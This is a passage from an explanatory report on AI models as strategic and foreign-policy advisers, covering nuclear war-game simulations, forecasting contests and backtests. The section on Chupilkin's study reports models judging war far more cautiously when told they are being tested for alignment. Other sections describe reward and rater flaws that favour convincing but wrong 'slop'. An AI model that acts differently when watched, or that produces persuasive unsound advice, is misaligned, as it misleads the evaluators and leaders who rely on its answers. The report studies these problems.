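Some of the contrast is reasonable. A team that trails by 15 points with two minutes left will lose unless something unlikely happens, so the coach should gamble. A state that loses part of a disputed sea zone still has a great deal to protect. Payne attributes the contrast to words such as "crisis" and "diplomacy", which lead the models to imitate a responsible statesman, much as sports vocabulary leads them to imitate a bold coach. When Payne removed the story and presented the choice to two of the models in mathematical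 symbols, they rated the options as equal every time, which supports this explanation.

Even in the international disputes, the wording of the scenario affected the models' choices. In the maritime crisis, they chose to match the rival's move 75% of the time when the text stressed what the state might lose and 45% when it stressed what the state might gain. OpenAI's o3 usually worked out that the options were worth the same, but its choices still changed with the wording. This is a risk for a leader whose staff write the prompt. An aide who favours a tough response will naturally describe the situation as a threat, and the model may recommend a tough response because of that description.

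One escalation in 700 decisions and nuclear use in 95% of games are compatible results because the tasks were very different. In the earlier experiment, a model decided once, negotiation guaranteed a gain and escalation usually failed. In the later one, a model that showed restraint lost territory turn after turn to an opponent that was escalating. Newer models can't fully explain the difference in results, because Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both experiments. The earlier experiment is evidence that models don't choose force every time they are asked about a border dispute, but it doesn't show how they would behave in a prolonged crisis.

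Diplomatic wording may not keep models from escalating in every language, either. When Payne translated the border dispute into French, the models chose to escalate in 6.4% of decisions about losses and 3.3% of those about gains. These rates are still low, but the models never escalated in the English version.

### Making a model more cautious

Wording can reduce escalation as well as increase it. Elbaum and Panter reran Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario with Mistral 7B, a small model they picked because its developer had given it little safety training. They tried two changes that any user could make. One was to lower the model's "temperature", which controls how random its output is. The other was to add a short instruction, such as asking the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate before it acts.

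Reducing the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%. The de-escalation instruction cut it by 57%, and the model took no nuclear actions when given that instruction. A 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, since simple measures remove much of the danger.

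They ran each version only ten times and with a single model, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems. The crisis still worsened over the 14 days, though less steeply. More importantly, they measured escalation and not whether the nations achieved their aims, a gap they acknowledge. Advice can be bad because it is too soft, and a model instructed to look for de-escalation might well have told Churchill to negotiate in 1940. The instruction also helps only if somebody thinks to add it, and a leader already convinced that a rival is cheating is unlikely to.

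### When a model is told that it is being tested

All of these experiments assume that models behave in a test roughly as they would in use. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) shows that a single sentence can undermine this assumption. Chupilkin told 20 models to imagine leading a country considering a full-scale war to force another government to change its policy. The prompt described five factors as low or high: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. The models rated their willingness to start the war from 0 to 100. They judged all 32 combinations ten times, both with and without the added first line "You are tested for alignment with human values".

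With the added line, average willingness fell by nearly two-thirds, from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. In the plain version, the probability of success had the largest influence on 17 models. With the line, that was true of only eight, and civilian deaths had the largest influence on the other 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and to public support. The weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly increase across the models.

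The sentence may have worked partly as an instruction. A model that reads "human values" learns which standard the user wants it to apply, and an honest adviser might reasonably adjust its answer. Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were deceiving anyone and didn't test whether subtler hints have the same effect. But an official asking about a real war won't normally include the sentence, and so may get less cautious answers than the models give in an announced safety test.

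The finding makes the other simulations' results less reliable. Few of the simulations are described to the model as a test of values, but countries called Alpha and Beta, numbered menus and demands for a one-letter answer make an exercise easy to recognise. A model that recognises one might behave better than it would in a real crisis, in which case the figures would understate the danger. It might also treat the exercise as a board game in which nobody dies, in which case the figures would overstate the danger.

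Comparisons between models are also unreliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26.8 without the added line, which was above the average for the 20 models, and 0.06 with it. A ministry choosing the most cautious product could select or reject it depending on how the test began. The best available remedy, which Chupilkin recommends, is to run each test with and without such cues and report how much the answers change.

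### How do human players compare?

People do things in war games that they would never do in office, so a 95% rate of nuclear use by AI models is harder to interpret without results from human players under the same rules. Most of these experiments had no such comparison.

Two studies do have human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared national-security experts with older models in a US-China war game with no nuclear options. The experts and the models agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. Whether the models looked more aggressive than the experts depended on the model and on how the researchers ran it. The level of aggression differed when the model wrote out the team's discussion before giving a decision, rather than giving the decision directly. These simulated discussions contained little real exchange between the players.

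*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1, on four exercises that American universities had run with graduate students. The exercises covered the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire, and the models received the same briefings and options as the students. In the first round, the models picked the same action as the student team between 25% and 54% of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. This is about the same as choosing at random, which would have matched the students between 17% and 33% of the time because each decision had three to six options.

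Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, so some of the escalation comes from the exercise rather than from AI. But Gemini, Claude and Mistral escalated more sharply than the students. All the models justified their choices mainly in terms of stability and cooperation, so a leader skimming the memo for its tone could miss how severe the recommended action was.

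A model can disagree with people without being wrong. The students were still learning, and experts disagree with one another. Jensen and colleagues said they didn't collect human answers because experts disagree, so a fair baseline would need experts with a wide range of views. Without that baseline, it's impossible to tell whether threatening nuclear force in 20% of scenarios is reckless or ordinary.

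### What would a right answer be?

Nobody can score these simulations against a list of correct answers. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, give three reasons. First, real diplomacy has no complete list of moves, because negotiators can invent new ones. Second, governments hide their intentions, and no one can observe what would have happened after a different choice. Third, governments want several things at once, such as security, legitimacy and re-election, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether a policy worked. Pozniak and Sania screened nearly 80,000 papers and found only 12 that tested AI on this kind of decision.

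One proposal is to break foreign-policy work into smaller tasks that experts can judge. An examiner could check whether a model flags that a report is out of date, lists the rival's plausible motives or states what information it lacks. Passing would not prove that the model's overall judgement is good, which is harder to establish on questions without precedent. But a failure would still be informative, and experts would not need to agree on how the crisis should end.

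Even with a perfect scoring system, these simulations would not show how a model gives advice, because a model can behave quite differently when it advises a leader than when it plays one. Payne told the model playing one of the nuclear leaders that its character was ambitious, dramatic and had a high tolerance for risk, so some of what followed was acting. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), a model advised a company's vice-president about investments. In 500 trials where earlier results had been bad and the vice-president wanted to commit more money, the model never supported the plan. The study involved business rather than war, but it suggests that a model can resist a user's wish to commit more to a failing plan when its job is to comment on someone else's decision.

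An adviser can also propose options beyond those it is given. Jensen and colleagues repeated some of their questions with "none of the above" as an extra option and let the models write their own proposals. On arms control, where the original options were to cooperate or not, the models rejected both in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. A model might, for example, have advised the head of government with the doubtful treaty to stay in if the rival accepts inspections, but the original format would have forced it to answer yes or no.

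## Why might AI be worse at strategy than at mathematics and code?

By late 2026, AI had proved famous theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In the same year, the models that Jensen and colleagues tested on international crises sometimes switched between nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations when only the order of the options changed. Mathematicians can check an AI's formal proof with a proof checker, a program that rejects the proof if any step fails, but no such program exists for a memo on whether a rival will keep a treaty.

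Strategic advice is usually hard to check, which matters during training as well as afterwards. AI has improved fastest on tasks where developers can tell quickly and reliably whether an answer is right. People disagree about how much this will hold AI back at strategy, because skills a model learns on checkable problems may carry over to problems that are hard to check.

### Learning from answers that a program can check

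Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Developers collect a large set of problems along with a program that can mark the answers, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. The model attempts each problem many times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. The program gives each attempt a reward *r*, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. In a simple version, the training algorithm then calculates

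advantage = *r* − (average *r* for that problem)

and adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

If 2 of 16 attempts at a proof succeed, the average reward is 0.125. Each success then has an advantage (its reward minus the average) of 0.875 and each failure −0.125, so training strongly reinforces whatever the model did in the two successful attempts. Nobody needs to know what the model did or be able to solve the problem. A fluent proof with a gap gets the same reward as gibberish. After developers repeat this over a huge number of problems, the model can end up better than any of the people who wrote the problems.

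Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the gains in code and mathematics to this method. It adds that the method is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction.

### Learning from outcomes and opinions

Developers could train a model on strategy using the outcomes of real decisions. Those outcomes are an unbiased signal, but a slow and noisy one, since a good decision can end badly through bad luck. Suppose an adviser's recommendations succeed 60% of the time. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage), it takes about 150 decisions with known outcomes to show that the adviser is better than a coin flip. A software company can run 150 tests in a minute, but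 a foreign ministry might need decades to make 150 comparable decisions, and it would never learn what the rejected options would have led to.

It is quicker to ask people instead which of two answers they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. But people can only reward the quality they notice.

To see how this can go wrong, imagine that raters compare two memos on the rival's intentions. One is correct and full of caveats, and the other is wrong but crisp. Suppose the raters spot the error 20% of the time and then choose the correct memo. When they miss it, they choose the crisp memo 70% of the time. These figures are invented. The wrong memo wins

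0.8 × 0.7 = 56%

of the comparisons, so the training makes answers like it more common. The raters would have to spot the error more than about 29% of the time before the training favoured the correct memo at all. Hiring experts should help, except where the experts themselves disagree.

### Understanding and building

Strategy shares these difficulties with a wider group of tasks. In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden separates "understanding", which includes forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, from "building", which includes coding, AI research and robotics, and lists four typical differences between the two.

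Builders get better feedback than strategists. An engineer who changes a circuit can simulate it the same day, while a minister who changes a sanctions policy may wait years for the effects and then struggle to separate them from everything else that happened. Builders can also rely more on precise mathematical models. Engineers can calculate the load a bridge can bear to within a known margin. The simple model of an AI race described earlier, with its stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma, is mathematically just as exact, but its answer depends on how likely doom is and how bad it would be, which nobody can measure.

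Technical problems are also more modular than strategic ones. A team can improve a battery's electrolyte while knowing little about the car. But an analyst judging whether a rival will cheat on a treaty has to weigh the rival's economy, its leader's domestic troubles, how technically easy it is to hide a data centre, and the history of earlier agreements, and a mistake about any of them can reverse the conclusion. Finally, strategic questions are more politically charged. An estimate of how dangerous an AI race is can threaten budgets and careers, so political bias can distort both the writing that a model learns from and the opinions of the people who rate its answers.

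Finnveden accepts that all four differences have exceptions. Building a new drug involves years of testing, for example, while some attempts to understand the world can be checked quickly, such as a forecast of next month's election. So AI could be good at some parts of a strategist's job and poor at others. It might predict a parliamentary vote well but misjudge whether winning it was worth the concessions. The hardest parts to train are often the ones with the highest stakes. As Finnveden notes, developers can measure whether they have built a powerful technology more easily than whether they have correctly forecast that releasing it will cause an irreversible catastrophe.

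### Too few examples

Wei Dai's explanation for the lag is that AI learns much less than a person does from each example and makes up for this by training quickly on far more of them. That works only where examples are easy to get in large numbers.

Suppose a person can learn a skill from 100 examples and a model needs 100,000. Developers can generate and mark 100,000 programming exercises, but there have been perhaps a few hundred serious international crises, and none about a treaty to limit the training of AI. A gifted diplomat can learn something from a dozen negotiations, but training a model on a dozen examples barely changes its behaviour.

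Models learn about strategy from the histories, memoirs and policy papers in their training text, so their memos can be quite good. But learning from human writing tends to produce ability close to that of the writers. AI surpassed human experts in games through reinforcement learning. If there aren't enough rewards to train on in strategy, AI advice may stay closer to the human level in that field while moving far beyond it in others.

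Simulated crises could supply the missing training examples, since a computer can run millions of them, but the model would learn whatever the simulation rewards. Payne's nuclear game rewards forceful moves, so a model trained on it would learn never to make concessions, which is right for the game but could be disastrous with real rivals. Developers could instead collect expert feedback on good reasoning in unsettled subjects, or find training methods that need fewer examples. Dai worries that such methods would make AI more capable at everything, including things that nobody is ready for.

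### Convincing answers that are wrong

Weak feedback could make AI advice mediocre, in which case leaders might learn to ignore it. A more worrying possibility is that it leads to slop, which is output that looks sound at first but is wrong or empty on the points that matter. Demski (2025), in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, describes asking models for help with original mathematics and getting plausible-looking proofs in which one step assumed the conclusion. With each new model, the errors took longer to find. Demski took this as a sign that models were becoming convincing faster than they were becoming correct.

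The post builds on an argument by John Wentworth about how slop could lead to disaster. An AI company develops a system that can speed up research, and asks it how to make a much more powerful successor safe. The system produces a plan that looks fine. Nobody can test the plan without building the successor, which would be deadly if the plan were wrong, and the company's researchers have little experience with the problem. They conclude that they have solved it and build the successor. Neither the company nor the AI has bad intentions. The scenario has the same structure as the treaty memo, with a research director in place of the head of government.

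Demski also tells of a developer who tried a tool that builds whole applications from a prompt. The first few simple examples seemed like magic, but the developer lost enthusiasm over the next few hours and concluded that the tool worked best on the sort of examples people try first. Demski expects the flaws in later systems to take days, then weeks, and eventually years to show. A leader may need to act on a strategic recommendation well before then.

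Weak metacognition, as well as poor rewards, may make AI worse at strategy. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, and people use it to catch many of their own errors. An experienced analyst stops halfway through to ask whether the question is still the right one, argues the other side, and decides which assumption needs more work. These habits are hard to learn from text because writers mostly publish their conclusions and leave out the false starts. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) makes a similar argument from neuroscience. It traces AI's uneven abilities to brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it, including metacognition, flexibility and social reasoning. It also argues that AI benchmarks mostly leave these functions out, so a high score may be weak evidence of them.

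*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta et al., 2025) compared the written reasoning of 18 models with recordings of people thinking aloud about the same problems. The people spent a much larger share of their effort managing their own thinking. As problems became less structured, the models narrowed their range of approaches when they should have widened it, and they often rechecked claims they had already verified. This is a bad pattern for strategy, where problems rarely have a clear structure. When the researchers prompted models to use the kind of thinking that suited the task, some improved substantially, but the prompt made results worse almost as often. Most of the models were small or are now old, so newer ones may well do better.

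### Is slop just weak AI?

A commenter on Demski's post objected that AI that produces slop is just AI that doesn't work very well. If its safety ideas sound good but fail, its ideas for building a more powerful successor should fail too, so the disaster in Wentworth's story would never start. On this view, greater capability will fix the problem, and powerful enough aligned AI will help everyone make fewer mistakes.

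Demski replied that researchers can quickly test whether a change makes a model score higher, throw away the changes that don't, and train the AI on the results, but they can't quickly test what the change will do several generations later. An AI could therefore be excellent at proposing changes with immediate effects and still produce slop about distant effects. Similarly, a government's AI adviser might draft a treaty well and accurately predict next week's reaction to it, but be unreliable on whether the treaty will hold for ten years.

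The commenter also doubted that slop is worse than other ways of failing. If AI can't solve the safety problem in time, people may build the dangerous system anyway, whether the AI gave them a bad plan or admitted it had none. Plenty of people already believe in bad plans that humans wrote. Demski conceded that the argument depends on "I don't know" being a much better answer than convincing slop. For a leader it often would be, because the head of government might be more likely to ask for inspections after hearing "I don't know" than after reading a confident memo. But a leader who has already decided to withdraw would gain little from the AI's honesty.

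Events since early 2025 support the commenter in mathematics. Models used to write proofs with hidden gaps and now prove open theorems, so that kind of slop did go away as AI improved. But mathematics has proof checkers, and Demski had even proposed asking for a machine-checkable version of a doubtful proof and counting it as a failure if the model couldn't provide one. Both sides would have predicted this progress, so it doesn't show which is right about strategy.

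### The case that judgement comes by default

Philosophy is the hardest case for the optimists, because it has no experiments to settle disputes and no agreed method. It also matters to strategy. A head of government deciding whether to race to build advanced AI must weigh a small chance of extinction against a larger chance of defeat, and may have to decide whether to make a threat that would be wrong to carry out.

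In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI could become very good at such questions. Philosophy needs hardly any contact with the physical world, so large numbers of AIs could make progress without waiting for laboratory experiments. People also know many things that they can't verify directly, for example that the universe wasn't created five minutes ago with the appearance of age. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, not for getting philosophy right, but it produced a general faculty of reason that also works on philosophy. If that happened by accident in humans, the post argues, it should be at least as achievable in AI, whose developers are trying to make it think clearly. Building superintelligence might then produce philosophical competence by default.

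Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that philosophers could create the missing feedback themselves. Excellent philosophy is easier to recognise than to write, so human philosophers could grade AIs until the AIs surpass them. Those AIs could then grade the next generation, and so on. On Forethought's podcast, Fin Moorhouse doubted that this would work as well as it needs to. Errors can build up from round to round. If each round has a 5% chance of rewarding the wrong kind of reasoning, the chance that ten rounds all go right is only about 60%.

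Recognising a good answer can be as hard as finding one. To confirm that a chess move is the best, a player has to consider the possible replies, the answers to those replies and so on, which is as hard as finding the move. Judging an argument or a strategy is similar. Computers became superhuman at chess anyway, but they could play millions of games, each with a clear result.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, and rates current models below doctoral students in philosophy but above most undergraduates. The post also acknowledges that better reasoning might only make an AI's beliefs more consistent with one another, in which case an AI with mistaken starting assumptions would remain mistaken. Still, Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI will probably get closer to the truth than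 people do, which is enough for a leader choosing between advisers.

Dai thinks that philosophy is harder to automate than other fields. Mathematics and science have explicit theories of sound reasoning, such as the axioms of set theory and Solomonoff induction, a formal method of prediction that favours simpler explanations. Philosophy has no comparable theory, so nobody can state precisely what an AI should learn. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that philosophy is a science and differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. If Williamson is right, methods that automate the other sciences have a better chance of working on philosophy. Even so, an AI might get less feedback on its philosophical mistakes, because it could adopt a false moral theory and still do its job well, whereas concluding that two and two make five would soon make it fail.

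The argument from philosophy applies to only part of strategy. An adviser needs evidence as well as good reasoning, because reasoning alone can't reveal what a rival government has secretly decided. Unlike most philosophy, though, strategy eventually produces outcomes. The optimists' better argument about strategy is therefore the general one that reasoning ability trained on problems with answers will also work on problems without them.

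### Measurements of the gap

In November 2026 researchers measured some of this difference. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures how long the tasks that models can complete would take a person. That length has grown exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated this work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

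These are among the most direct measurements of judgement available, but they cover only two narrow tasks. A test that METR's experts find useful is also a high bar that many human researchers would not meet.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, so their claim is about the difference between the two kinds of task. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This shows a gap at one point in time, and they will need the repeat evaluations they plan to run on newer models to show that it is growing. Narayanan has since said that the agents' limits in creativity and judgement might be overcome in the near future. He thinks a deeper problem is that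 people pursue productivity, which is obvious at once, instead of real scientific progress, which becomes clear only in retrospect.

Records of work inside AI companies offer similar evidence, but it is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. That division could reflect the agents' poor judgement, or a decision to keep people in control. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of how long a task AI can complete 80% of the time. The length implied by benchmark scores was 33 times what OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times what Google measured in its own. However, real work is messy in many ways, and unclear instructions or sprawling code may account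 for much of the difference.

How easily work can be checked only partly explains where AI does well. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a finished model. Programmers can test both kinds of work. Some of AI's weakness in strategy may therefore come from complexity or unfamiliarity, which better models could overcome without any new source of feedback.

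### What evidence would separate the two sides?

The most direct test is to track judgement and technical skill across several generations of models. If the share of AI-designed tests that METR's staff find useful rises from zero about as fast as coding ability improves, that would support the view that judgement comes by default. If it stays near zero while coding ability improves quickly, that would support Dai's explanation. If a company trains a model specifically on judgement, however, an improvement would show that people can teach judgement, but it wouldn't be evidence that judgement comes by default.

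Researchers could also test whether skill carries over to slow questions without waiting years for the answers. Finnveden suggests training highly capable models only on old data and asking them for long-range forecasts. For example, a model trained only on text from before 1986 could advise on arms control with the Soviet Union, and historians could compare its advice with what followed. The historians still couldn't see what a different policy would have produced. But if models that are better at mathematics also gave better advice on such cases, without any training in strategy, the optimists would have the evidence they now lack.

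Slop needs a different test, because the two sides disagree about whether better models produce more advice that experts approve at first but later reject. Experts could grade AI memos on the day they receive them and again a year later, after thorough checking. Suppose they approve 60% of an older model's memos at first and still approve 50% a year later, while for a newer model the figures are 90% and 60%. The newer model gives better advice, but 30% of its memos misled the experts, compared with 10% of the older model's, as Demski would expect. If the newer model instead scored 80% and 75%, only 5% of its memos would have misled them, which would support the commenter who called slop a symptom of weak AI. A foreign ministry could start collecting these grades now, using memos that its staff already request.

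## How reliable is AI advice on questions without precedent?

AI now forecasts about as well as professional human forecasters on short-term questions with clear answers. It may be much less reliable on questions without precedent, such as whether a pause in AI development will hold, because good forecasts usually start from how similar cases turned out. Even an AI adviser with more historical knowledge than any official may be unable to tell which past cases apply.

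### Why the transition has few precedents

An adviser who is asked whether a coalition government will survive the year can draw on hundreds of earlier coalitions, but no country has yet been through a period in which AI does most intellectual work. A model's training text contains plenty of speculation about such a period but no record of how one turned out, so the model can learn what people expect but not whether they are right.

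An AI adviser can base a forecast about an unprecedented event on a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, but different reference classes can lead to different forecasts. Competition to build advanced AI resembles the nuclear arms race, in which governments owned the technology from the start. It also resembles competition between drug companies, which develop products that governments license. An adviser that starts from the arms race will predict that governments will take over the leading AI companies, while one that starts from the drug industry will not.

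AI also changes how people behave. Most evidence about how a foreign ministry responds to threats comes from a time when its officials decided without AI, so it is a poorer guide to what they will do if they now consult a chatbot. A forecast can also affect the outcome. If the head of government who received the treaty memo withdraws from the treaty and the rival responds with a crash programme, the memo's wrong forecast will look right.

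Finally, familiar concepts may no longer apply. An AI company's researchers used to be its workforce, and its computing power was equipment. As AI agents take over research, computing power also becomes part of the workforce. An AI adviser that counts only the human staff will misjudge the company, even if its figures are correct.

### Which past cases count?

Suppose AI companies have agreed, with their governments' support, to stop training more powerful models for two years, and a head of government asks an AI whether the pause will hold. The pause has features of both a treaty and a voluntary industry pledge. Suppose also that comparable treaties have held 70% of the time and voluntary industry pledges 15% (both figures are invented).

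Forecasters often grade probabilities with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. If the true chance is *q* and the adviser says *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The term *q*(1 − *q*) is unavoidable, because even someone who knows the true chance can't know the outcome. The rest, (*p* − *q*)², is the excess penalty for misjudging the chance. If the pause has a 15% chance of holding, an adviser who says 70% incurs an expected excess penalty of (0.70 − 0.15)² = 0.3025, while one who averages the two classes and says 42.5% incurs about 0.076, a quarter as much.

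Averaging is also safer when nobody knows which class is right. If both are equally likely, an adviser who always picks treaties has an excess of 0.3025 half the time and none the other half, which averages about 0.151. An adviser who gives the average forecast of 42.5% has an excess of about 0.076 either way. A forecast of 70% has a lower expected excess than 42.5% only if the chance that the pause will behave like a treaty is above 75%.

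A worse mistake is to report only the uncertainty within one reference class. If 140 of 200 treaties held, the 95% confidence interval is about 64% to 76%. With 2,000 treaties and the same success rate, it would narrow to between 68% and 72%. Neither range includes the chance that the pause is more like an industry pledge, in which case its chance of holding is 15%. More data on treaties would make the adviser more confident without making treaties more likely to be the right comparison.

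Reporting only the 42.5% figure has a drawback too, because it leaves out what the estimate depends on. A more useful memo would give the pause about a 70% chance if governments can inspect data centres and about a 15% chance if they have to rely on what the companies report. The head of government could then try to get inspections into the agreement. Neither class might fit, however, and the true chance could be below 15% or above 70%.

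### How well AI forecasts now

Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. A year earlier they had won by 20 points. If the two teams were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time. The result is effectively a tie, though it doesn't prove that the teams are equal.

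Individual results favour people slightly more. When Metaculus ranked people and bots individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question. Anyone relying on a bot therefore needs to know which bots are good. Finding out requires a track record on similar questions, and a leader facing an unprecedented question has no such record to consult.

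Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots, for the first time in 2026. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) considers such tournaments closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. But de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, now thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters, having argued a year earlier that they could not compete.

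Results are similar on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI with superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer questions, and it acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time.

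Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that those superforecasters worked largely alone, although people forecast better in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result. Its more serious objection is that some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and the AI may simply copy the market price. When the institute showed GPT-4.5 those prices, the model's forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. According to *The copier line*, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it.

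Copying a well-informed crowd is sensible, but it works only where a crowd has already made a forecast. A head of government with a secret intelligence report has no market forecast to copy. Copying is less likely to explain AI's success on the questions that ForecastBench generates from sources such as economic and conflict statistics, where 17 AI entries provisionally ranked above the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that such questions suit AI because they involve looking up a lot of data and working out base rates, meaning how often something has happened before.

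### From short questions to long ones

Typical questions in Metaculus' spring 2026 contest were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. Such questions are exactly defined, and anyone can look up the answers within months. De Neufville thinks AI's main advantage is that it can do a week's research in half an hour and base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies. For example, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question. This advantage is smaller on questions without precedent, because they have no historical frequencies to draw on.

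A more capable model may even do worse at longer range. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) compares 28 models' forecasts over different lengths of time. At the shortest range, more capable models were more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy (1 would be a perfect match). At the longest, they tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.42. Their forecasts allowed for a crash at least as well as those of weaker models, but they raised their highest estimates to follow the current trend, which made them much less accurate when the trend broke. The long-range result is uncertain, since its 95% interval runs from −0.72 to −0.02 and the test used only six types of question. Still, a ministry's best model for forecasting next month's election may not be its best for forecasting the next decade.

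Besides a probability, leaders need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so, as de Neufville points out. Their questions are often conditional, such as whether a rival will start a crash programme if the government withdraws from a treaty. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. The experts Alexander interviewed expect gradual improvement but think AI still trails the best superforecasters on such questions.

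Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a leader about causes. Suppose states usually withdraw from treaties that are already collapsing. Rivals will then often start crash programmes after a withdrawal, and an adviser can correctly predict this. But the forecast doesn't show how a rival that had been complying would react to a withdrawal. One remedy is to make many conditional forecasts that also specify other facts, such as whether the treaty was already in trouble. Ten yes-or-no facts have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but feasible for AI.

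To check whether this works, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can reload and replay with one thing changed. They can then see what the change caused, which is impossible with a real treaty. However, the game's rules stay the same in every replay, so a good result would be weak evidence that AI can cope when a new technology changes the rules.

Contest scores can also reward the wrong skills. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but does no better than chance on the coin flips has an average Brier score of about 0.125 (lower is better). A forecaster with no special insight into rare events but some skill on the coin flips can score about 0.1. The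 first forecaster would rank lower, even though a leader worried about a rare disaster should prefer that forecaster's advice.

Forecasting systems can also win contests by gambling. In 2024, the answers to many questions about 2025 depended on who would win the US presidential election. A system that treated one candidate's victory as certain had roughly an even chance of an excellent score, and a better chance of coming top than a well-calibrated system that allowed for both results. Questions about the transition to advanced AI may similarly depend on a few unknowns, such as how fast AI improves, so the adviser with the best record may have made one lucky bet.

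### Testing advice on the past

A leader who must decide now can't wait ten years to check an adviser's ten-year forecasts. Researchers therefore use backtests, in which a model answers questions as if it were some earlier date, but the model's training data may already contain the answers.

Answers can also leak in less obvious ways. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a researcher in 2025 who asks a model to imagine that it is 2021 and predict whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the researcher can already grade the question, the answer must be no. Search engines also leak later information. When they searched for "jan 6" and excluded pages dated 2020 or later, the top results were about US politics, though the date became strongly linked with politics only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Telling the model to ignore later events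 doesn't solve the problem, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably judge which period their knowledge comes from.

Even a partial leak can distort the results. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a leak as moving the forecast some fraction *w* of the way from the model's honest answer to the true outcome. The remaining error is then (1 − *w*) times its original size, and because the Brier score squares the error, the score falls by a share of

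1 − (1 − *w*)².

Leaked information about the outcome removes 75% of the penalty if it moves the forecast halfway to the truth, and 51% if it moves it 30% of the way. A model that retains only a little information about how a crisis ended could therefore appear much better at strategy than it is.

Researchers usually check for leaks by comparing a model's scores on events from before and after the end of its training data, and treat better scores on the earlier events as a warning sign. Zhang and Stadie tried a similar comparison on five leading models, using only events from after their training data ended, and four still did better on the earlier events. These models could not have memorised the answers. They did better because their training data was less out of date for the earlier events. With better methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in five models at the dates they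 tested. Backtests can therefore be useful if researchers have a sound comparison, such as a similar model that can't have seen the answers.

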